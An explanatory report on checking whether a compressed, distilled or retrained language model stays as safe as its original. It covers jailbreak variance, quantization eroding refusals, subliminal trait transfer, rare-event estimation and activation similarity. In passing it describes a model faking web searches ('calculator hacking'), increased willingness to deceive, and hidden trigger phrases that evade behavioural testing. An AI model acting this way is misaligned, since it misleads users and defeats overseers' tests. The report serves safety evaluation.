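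Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied how the seed affects safety. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Chang and colleagues started with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, trained on 25 mixtures of text with three seeds per mixture. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks and, for pairs of models, correlated the success rates of the individual prompts.

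| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts' success rates |
|---|---|
| The original training run | 0.984 |
| The training text but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

Changing the run altered the pattern of weaknesses far more than changing the training text did. Repeating a run with the same seed hardly made the patterns more alike (0.844), because graphics processors don't reproduce a long run exactly. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of the pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of the pairs that shared only the training text. A developer who retrains a model on the same data can't assume that the old list of successful attacks still applies. Chang and colleagues held the training recipe constant, not the benchmark score, and their largest models are tiny by 2026 standards.

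The problem may be smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their seeds. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Even where models agree on ordinary text, that doesn't imply they agree on jailbreaks.

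Later training stages also add variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for five versions of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82.

### Refusals after quantization

Several studies have found quantized copies that scored about as well as the original model on benchmarks but refused far fewer harmful requests. They differed in this way even though a quantized copy comes from the same training run as its original and so should match it much more closely than a retrained model would.

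*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests this most directly. It examines whether a developer can skip the safety tests after seeing that a compressed copy of a model still writes well. Kadadekar assembled 51 combinations of model and number format from six models. Six combinations were baselines, and the other 45 were copies made with AWQ, GPTQ or the formats of llama.cpp, which range from 8 bits down to about 2. Each went through the same tests of writing quality and safety, and the safety tests included a set of harmful requests.

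Kadadekar calls a combination a "hidden danger" if its quality score falls by no more than 2 points, or rises, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. He found nine, which included seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
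| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | llama.cpp, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The most dramatic rows matter least to a developer who tests for equivalence. Kadadekar's rule limits only how far quality may fall, so a copy whose score rises by 8 points still counts as unchanged. But compression discards information, and a large improvement afterwards is a sign that the model's behaviour has changed. A test with a 2-point margin in both directions, as in TOST, would reject the first three copies and the last one. The refusal rates of the other five fell by 12 to 23 points, which is still far too much for a developer who relies on those refusals.

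Comparing the models' internal "refusal directions" would not have exposed the problem either. A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing a request. Kadadekar compared this direction in each AWQ and GPTQ copy with the one in its original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.97 for every copy, including those that had stopped refusing most requests. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't show whether harmful requests still push the activations as far along that direction as they did in the original. It also doesn't measure what the later layers do with the result, which is one reason why comparing features takes more than comparing directions.

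The study is limited to models with at most about 7 billion weights. It also relied on AI models to judge the responses, although a second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and the study still found every hidden danger when it used the second judge's labels. The quality scores measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer and how coherent it is, so the study doesn't show that these copies would have matched their originals on an exam.

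In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) compressed five models of 7 to 8 billion weights with GPTQ and tested them on medical exam questions and 450 harmful medical requests. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, from 29.7% to 29.2%, and its refusal rate on the harmful requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. These are drops of 0.5 and 6.6 percentage points. The paper reports them as 1.7% and 17.8%, which are relative to the original scores.

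MedMCQA is weak evidence that the copy kept its medical knowledge, because the model scored only 29.7% to begin with and guessing among four options would score 25%. MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, is better evidence, and there the copy's score went from 59.6% to 58.9%. The copy refused about 30 fewer of the 450 requests. That drop is roughly twice the standard error even if we treat the two sets of responses as unrelated, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Twagirayezu and Mitra also report that the copy's score on emergency cases fell by more than a quarter, but there were only 19 cases.

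A model can also lose safety behaviour by becoming more willing to deceive people, not just by answering dangerous requests. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen3-4B with the original on 300 prompts per test. One 4-bit copy followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% against 83.3%), but it went along with requests to deceive someone 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%. It complied with requests for more serious violations 19.0% of the time, up from 14.7%, a change that could be chance with 300 prompts. A wider set of ordinary tests would have revealed a problem, because the copy also lost 8 points on typical user requests and 4 points on MMLU.

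### Compression that leaves refusals intact

Other copies came through with their refusals unharmed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from the developer's own safety tests on a language model and two compressed versions:

| Version | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 4-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% |

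The effect on refusals depends on precision. None of Kadadekar's hidden dangers used a llama.cpp format with more than 4 bits, and in those higher-precision formats the refusal rate, as scored by the AI judge, never changed by more than 2.7 points. Twagirayezu and Mitra also found no measurable loss of refusals in their 8-bit copies.

At 4 bits, the outcome depends on the model and the method. The AWQ copy in Agnihotri and colleagues' study complied with slightly fewer serious violations than the original (11.0% against 14.7%). *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how compression affects a model's recognition of danger, notes that earlier research found that compression strengthened refusals in some cases and weakened them in others. A model that refuses more isn't equivalent to the original either, because it may refuse more harmless requests.

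Developers can also choose a compression method that tries to preserve safety. Most methods minimise the average difference between the copy's outputs and the original's on ordinary text, which rarely calls for a refusal. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed this objective in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rewarding the copy for staying close to the original and penalising it for resembling the version from before safety training. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probabilities safety training had changed most.

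With both the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, this copy averaged 65.5% on 11 general tasks, compared with 65.3% for the best existing method. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, it scored 60.1% and the existing method scored 57.5%. The SafetyBench advantage was smaller on Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points). SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick out the safe answer, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

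The comparison by Wee and colleagues also includes two uncompressed models that illustrate the basic problem better than any of the compressed copies. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% on the general tasks before instruction and safety training and 68.0% after it. On SafetyBench, its score rose from 50.3% to 62.6%. The two models are not interchangeable, but the general tasks hardly distinguish them.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

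A different risk of distillation is that the new model picks up traits nobody intended to teach it. Cloud and colleagues found a form of this that they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to them. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. It occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

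Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured subliminal learning in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained each student on 7,500 number sequences and tracked the probability that it would begin its answer to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" with the teacher's favourite animal. That probability rose by 9.1 percentage points on average in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.8 in Llama-3-8B and not at all in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the teacher had no favourite animal, it hardly changed in any of them.

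Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. They compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference. This gave a single vector, which they call a steering vector because adding it to the activations of an untouched model steers the model toward the same preference. Their explanation then goes as follows:

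1. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations by roughly this vector, whatever the teacher is writing about.
2. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, in a way that depends on the particular model and means nothing to a human reader.
3. A student that starts from the same model can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, so training produces that shift.
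4. When someone later asks the student about animals, the same shift makes it name the teacher's favourite.

Two interventions support this explanation. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, it lost more than half of its preference. The explanation also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For some of the 16 animals they tried, neither adding the vector nor training on the teacher's numbers made the model name the animal. The explanation also accounts for the need for a shared starting model, because in a different model the same number choices don't correspond to the same direction.

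Blank and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank training, a popular technique that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also required an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that scales the updates for each weight separately, but nearly all language models are trained with one.

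A developer who tests only for the teacher's own trait can miss other changes in the student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how the student's probability for each of the 30 changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other trait rose by a larger proportion than that of the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher given emerald as its favourite colour could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. They too used only teachers and students that started from the same model.

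Suppose a company instructs a model to adopt a persona, has it write 10,000 solutions to math problems, and trains a copy of the model on them. The company then checks the copy's math score and reads a sample of the solutions. Neither check would detect that the copy has taken on part of the persona. The risk is much lower if the company instead trains a smaller model from another family, or if it trains all of the copy's weights.

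### Expressed preferences at equal capability

The experiments on distillation also come closest to a controlled comparison of models that are equally capable but express different preferences. Yanagisawa and colleagues had two kinds of teacher write solutions to GSM8K problems, one kind with a favourite animal and one without. They discarded wrong solutions and any that mentioned the animal, trained students on the rest, and measured both the students' GSM8K accuracy and their preference for the animal. The figures are changes in percentage points:

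| Student | Accuracy, neutral teacher | Accuracy, biased teacher | Preference, neutral teacher | Preference, biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +35.2 | +34.8 | +0.03 | +0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +29.3 | +23.9 | −0.04 | +13.32 |
| Average of five models | +25.2 | +23.0 | −0.17 | +3.32 |

The two Llama students are closely matched in capability, and their preferences differ by less than one point. The Gemma students differ much more in preference, but the student of the biased teacher also scored 5.4 points lower in math. The experiment therefore shows that models with nearly equal scores can differ in preference, but not that the difference can be large. Even so, a math score 5 points below expectation would not lead anyone to suspect that a model's favourite animal had changed.

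As a remedy, Yanagisawa and colleagues tested penalising the student early in training for departing from its starting model, then relaxing the penalty. This cut the average rise in preference from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while the gain in accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2.

Favourite animals are a convenient stand-in for more important values, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to those values. D'Amour and colleagues' work on pronouns is closer to a value of practical importance. Their 100 models had accuracies within half a point of each other but differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. Few studies appear to match current language models on capability and then compare their moral or political judgements.

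### Choosing the tests

A developer can't test everything, but the way the new model came about suggests where to look first:

| How the new model was made | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 bits | Little, in the models studied so far | A moderate set of harmful and harmless requests |
| Quantized to 4 bits or fewer | Refusals and willingness to deceive, depending on model and method | A large set of such requests, compared prompt by prompt |
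| Distilled from a teacher with the same starting model | Preferences and style unrelated to the task | Broad questions about preferences, put to the starting model as well |
| Retrained with a new seed | Which jailbreaks work, and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | A fresh search for jailbreaks, and data from sources outside the training set |

The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. For a distilled model, the questions about preferences should go well beyond the trait the developer suspects, given what Zhao and Zhong found. Comparing the distilled model with the starting model shows what distillation added. A comparison with the teacher alone would miss this, because an inherited trait makes the distilled model and the teacher look more alike.

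Gains and losses cancel in refusal rates, as they do in accuracy. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a study of compressing the intermediate results a model stores while writing, therefore measures the share of requests refused by the original that the compressed version answers. Overall refusal rates put only loose bounds on this share. Beam's 16-bit version refused 88.9% of harmful requests and its 4-bit version refused 88.5%. If the 4-bit version refused only requests that the original also refused, it newly answered about 0.5% of the requests the original refused. If it refused everything the original answered, it could have newly answered as many as 13%. For Qwen2.5-7B in the clinical study, the 17.8% relative loss is the lowest this share could be.

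The number of prompts limits what the test can show. If the new model is really as safe as the old one and 8% of the outcomes change, 450 harmful requests give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall in refusal rate of 3.3 points. Ruling out a fall of 2 points takes about 1,240 requests. (These figures are for a one-sided test, since extra refusals show up in the harmless requests.)

Responses also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% even at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends at least three samples per prompt. As with benchmark answers, the developer should repeat the runs on the original model too.

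The method of counting refusals can matter more than the compression. Kadadekar counted them with both an AI judge and a rule that searches for typical phrases, and the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points for one copy of Mistral 7B. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge put the average success rate of their jailbreaks at 52.8%, but a check against human labels reduced it to 27.8%. Such errors don't distort a comparison if they affect both models equally, but a compressed model may phrase its refusals differently. In Kadadekar's data, the copies that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. People should therefore read a sample of the responses, especially those where the two models' labels differ.

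Kadadekar used that change in phrasing as a quick screen. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case for full safety testing, and classed 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low-risk. But he chose the thresholds using the same 45 copies, so a developer would have to recalibrate the screen before using it on other models. He also doesn't treat a low-risk result as proof of safety.

### Are safety tests just more benchmarks?

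One could object that these tests replace one benchmark with several others. A set of harmful requests is also a fixed list of prompts with a score, and two models could get the same score on it but respond differently to the next request. D'Amour and colleagues' results support the objection. They ran their BERT models on a range of tests with altered sentences and found that, except for tests of the same skill, a model's result on one was usually a poor guide to its result on another. For instance, passing a test with spelling errors is weak evidence of how a model will do on one with added negations.

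A direct test is still much better evidence of safety than an accuracy score, even though the objection is right about what a pass means. To infer safety from accuracy, the developer would need the two to move together predictably. Kadadekar checked 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every one the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. So no formula could estimate a new model's change in safety from its change in quality. With a refusal test, the developer only has to generalise from some harmful requests to others.

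A failure is also more conclusive than a pass. If the copy reliably answers 30 requests that the original reliably refused, the two models are not equivalent for safety purposes, regardless of their results on other tests.

A pass is more informative if the prompts were written after the new model was final, because they can't have influenced its training or compression. Searching for jailbreaks on the new model itself is better still, since this targets its own weaknesses instead of rechecking the old model's. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters most after retraining. Even so, a test of a few thousand prompts will probably miss a behaviour that appears once in a million requests.

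## Estimating behaviours too rare for a benchmark to show

If two models behave identically except on a fraction e of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most e. A behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000 can therefore change a score by at most 0.01 percentage points. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, each question accounts for about 0.08 points. Even if the questions came from the same source as users' requests, there would be an 88% chance that none triggered the behaviour. Yet it would appear about 1,000 times in ten million requests.

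### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer checks n outputs, on inputs drawn at random from those the model will meet in use, and none of them shows the behaviour. If the true rate is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary is where

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

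For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so the boundary is r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean outputs | Highest rate still possible | Occurrences this allows in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 100 |

The bound of 3/n holds only at 95% confidence and when the behaviour never occurs in the n outputs. A single occurrence raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and a higher confidence level also raises it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw no failures in a million samples, but their upper bound was 0.00053%, or 5.3/n, because they used a 99% interval.

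If a behaviour's rate is far below 1/n, directly sampling n outputs almost always gives an estimate of zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that direct sampling then can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Comparing two rare rates

A developer who is replacing a model needs to know whether the new one fails more often than the old one, which takes more data than bounding a single rate. For small rates p₁ and p₂, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

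n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

samples from each model. To tell 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, that is 7.85 × 0.0003/0.0001², or about 235,000 from each. With that many samples, we would expect about 24 failures from one model and 47 from the other. The gap of 23 or so is 2.8 times its standard deviation, which is just enough.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of samples needed. If the worse model fails on every prompt that the better one fails on, churn is only 1 in 10,000, and about 78,000 prompts are enough to detect the difference. If the two models fail on different prompts, sharing prompts doesn't help. Showing that two models with a rate of 1 in 10,000 are equivalent, using TOST with a margin of 1 in 10,000, would take about 171,000 unmatched samples from each.

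Differences of this size do occur between models with nearly perfect scores. Kim and colleagues generated many versions of one school mathematics problem by changing its names and numbers, and took the majority answer from 16 attempts at each version. The three models they tested had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, each model would probably make at most one mistake.

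OpenAI has enough traffic to measure rare behaviours directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their automatic graders found hateful content in 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 38 from GPT-5.1, 18 from GPT-5.2 and 39 from GPT-5.4. These rates vary more than threefold, although the graders found no hateful content in at least 99.96% of each model's responses.

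To predict such rates before a release, they take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. Most predictions fell within a factor of two to five of the rate measured later. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall, but the simulated responses gave better predictions where rates had changed by at least half.

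The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the rate measured later was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live system. A developer who compares an old model's results in live use with a new model's test results could mistake such a difference for a change in the model.

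### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether an output showed the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model produces the behaviour when given that query. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.001. A test that samples one output would almost always fail to distinguish this query from one the model never answers.

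Small elicitation probabilities add up. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour. Often, though, a few queries carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore test m queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, a far larger number, that the model will meet in use. Their main method has five steps:

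1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many outputs or by computing the probability of one particular output.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate the share S of all queries that would score at least as high. With 900 queries, S is about 1/900 for the highest score and 10/900 for the tenth.
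4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they come from. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls along a straight line at high scores.

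Suppose the line puts the worst of 900 queries at an elicitation probability of 0.001, which is a score of −1.93, and the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast score for 90,000 queries is then −0.93, which is a probability of about 8%. The developer should therefore expect some query in use to elicit the behaviour about 8% of the time, even though no query seen so far does so more than 0.1% of the time.

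Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

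Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed output as a stand-in for all harmful ones. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The forecast is also based on only ten points, so a different set of test queries can change it considerably.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled "toxic". They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

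They show that a forecast can be too low because the line bends beyond the test data, or because people in real use send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. They tested the second case with a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The ten highest test scores then came only from ordinary attempts, so extending their line did not predict the attacks.

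### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling makes the rare behaviour common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. They sample responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. If p(x) is the original's probability of writing response x and q(x) is the altered version's, the estimate from k responses is

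(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original gives one particular harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered version gives it half the time. In 500 samples, the altered version gives it about 250 times, and each occurrence is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original's true rate. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none contained the harmful reply.

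Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and that their estimates match those from 10 to 20 times as many direct samples. That check is weak for the rarest outputs. They used 10,000 direct samples per query, which would contain only one harmful response on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and they left out queries for which direct sampling found none. Some of their estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, are far too small to confirm by direct sampling.

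The altered version must also be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. If it rarely produces one kind of harmful response, most estimates will miss that kind and come out too low. The method also needs access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts can't use it.

A safety test that used only each model's most likely response to a query would have scored Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equal, since both responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 queries. But after 10,000 sampled responses per query, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

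Kim and colleagues apply the same reweighting to inputs. Failures can cluster on particular inputs. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction in the question was 2/7. Kim and colleagues learn where failures are concentrated, sample those inputs more often, and give those results less weight to compensate. In the best case this needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling, but in most cases the reduction was less than tenfold. The method works poorly when failures are spread evenly.

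*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a second model. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts sampling toward unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the behaviour.

### How much the prompts matter

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They start with random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on those, and again keep the most extreme 10%. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of the original distribution. The method requires only sending prompts and reading responses.

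They studied two costly malfunctions, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that get stuck repeating themselves. On the same distribution of prompts, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning across ten open models. (The text of the paper gives 0.39% as the lowest, but one of its tables contains the lower figure.)

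Changing the prompts mattered almost as much. Eshra and colleagues built prompts from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from that of a small Qwen model. The choice of prompts can also decide whether two models look equivalent:

| Prompts built from the vocabulary of | Repetition, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Repetition, Qwen3.8-27B |
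|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.61% | 0.09% |

The two models are nearly tied on the first set of prompts, but their rates differ about sevenfold on the second. Neither row shows the rate that users would see, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. These prompts are odd strings of about 40 tokens, and a safety filter blocked 73% of them before they reached Claude Sonnet 4.6.

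Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording also changed the probability of a harmful response, often by several orders of magnitude. They had another model paraphrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. A test set with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk in that request.

Recent traffic from the service itself is the best source of prompts. Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when they used recent ChatGPT conversations, and by 2.44 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The second result is encouraging for developers who have no private traffic, though old chats are a poor guide to how people will use a model with new tools. An estimated rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to produce it.

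### Recognising the behaviour

All of these methods assume that the test inputs come from the distribution the model will see in use, and that a detector, usually another AI model, recognises the behaviour when it happens. If the detector catches only half the cases, finding none in n outputs gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

False alarms can also outnumber real cases. If the behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 outputs and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, then among 300,000 outputs it will flag about 300 harmless ones and at most three real cases. People can read 300 flagged outputs and discard the false alarms, but they can't read the other 299,700 to find the cases the detector missed.

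A detector for known behaviours will also miss new ones. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of their simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 responses and set a detection limit of roughly 0.003%. This is higher than the 0.0004% or so given by the rule of three because they assumed that the audit would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

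Their graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. If a new model's reasoning reveals less than the old one's, the new model's measured rate of deception could fall even if it deceives just as often.

### A trigger that nobody tries

Suppose a model behaves normally unless its prompt contains one particular ten-token phrase. Direct sampling will almost certainly never include the phrase. The elicitation probabilities of other queries carry no information about it, so Jones and colleagues' line will pass far below the elicitation probability of a query that contains it. Angell and colleagues' method estimates the risk of a query that someone has already chosen, so it doesn't help when nobody has chosen a query containing the phrase.

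Methods that search for dangerous inputs work best when a partly correct input makes the model slightly more likely to misbehave, because the search can then build toward the full trigger phrase. With an all-or-nothing trigger, getting nine of ten tokens right has no more effect than getting none right, so the search has nothing to guide it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a similar failure in small models, for outputs with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, searches often found no input that triggered them and returned an estimate of exactly zero.

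Parulekar and Liu avoid this by searching through possible activations instead of possible texts. But they have to assume a distribution for the activations, which they fit to a sample from ordinary inputs. If the phrase produced activations unlike any in the sample, the fitted distribution would give little reason to expect them.

An estimate near zero would be correct for ordinary users, who would almost never type the trigger phrase by accident. But someone who knows the phrase can type it every time, so how often the behaviour occurs in use depends on that person, not on the distribution the developer sampled. If an original model lacked the trigger and its replacement had it, these methods would probably all give the same results for both. To rule out the trigger from behaviour alone, the developer would need a proof that covers every possible input.

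## Measuring how similar the internal activations are

A behavioural test can reveal a difference between two models only on inputs where the difference changes the output. A developer who has both models' weights can also compare their activations, which may differ even where the outputs agree. Researchers have proposed many scores that reduce this comparison to one number. These scores can give very different results for the same two models, because each is unaffected by different changes to the activations and weights the rest differently.

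### Collecting the activations

The procedure is nearly the same for every score:

1. Run the same n inputs through both models.
2. Choose one layer in each model and record its activations. In a language model, this also means choosing a position, such as the last token of the prompt.
3. Put the activations into two matrices, X for the original and Y for the copy. Row i must belong to the same input in both, but the columns don't have to correspond.
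4. Centre each column by subtracting its average, so that a constant shift makes no difference.
5. Compute the score.

Some scores require both layers to have the same number of units, as Klabunde and colleagues note. If the layers differ in width, the developer can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros.

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of score. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by a fixed amount g along some direction. If a share p of the test requests is harmful, this difference adds g²p(1 − p) to the variance along that direction. This term is 0.25g² when half the requests are harmful, but only 0.0099g² when 1% are. Most of the scores give more weight to directions with more variance, so a difference in how the models encode harmful requests can have little effect on the score when the test set is ordinary text.

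The number of inputs also affects how stable a similarity score is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA, the most widely used score, was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images. A version that gives more weight to inputs close to each other varied slightly more than linear CKA, even with 30,000 images.

### Seven scores on one example

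Suppose a developer records two units in each model for 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. Let u, v and w be three unrelated columns of 1,000 numbers, each with an average of zero and squares that add up to 1. Column u measures the length of the request, v flags whether it is harmful, and w flags whether it is phrased as a question. The two matrices are

X = [10u, v] and Y = [10u, w].

The original model's later layers use v to determine when it refuses. The copy has lost v, so a probe for harmful requests would do no better than guessing on Y. But request length accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance in both models.

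Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combination of X's columns and the weighted combination of Y's columns that correlate most strongly:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weights a and b.

It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Here ρ₁ is 1, because both models contain u. The remaining directions, v and w, are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ is 0 and the average is 0.5.

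CCA gives every direction the same weight, however little the activations vary along it. In a real layer, thousands of noisy directions can therefore dominate the average. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adds a step before CCA that keeps only the directions with the most variance in each model, usually enough to cover 99% of the total. In the example, SVCCA keeps only u for both models, so it gives a perfect score of 1.

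Morcos and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2018, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). It keeps all the correlations but averages them with weights:

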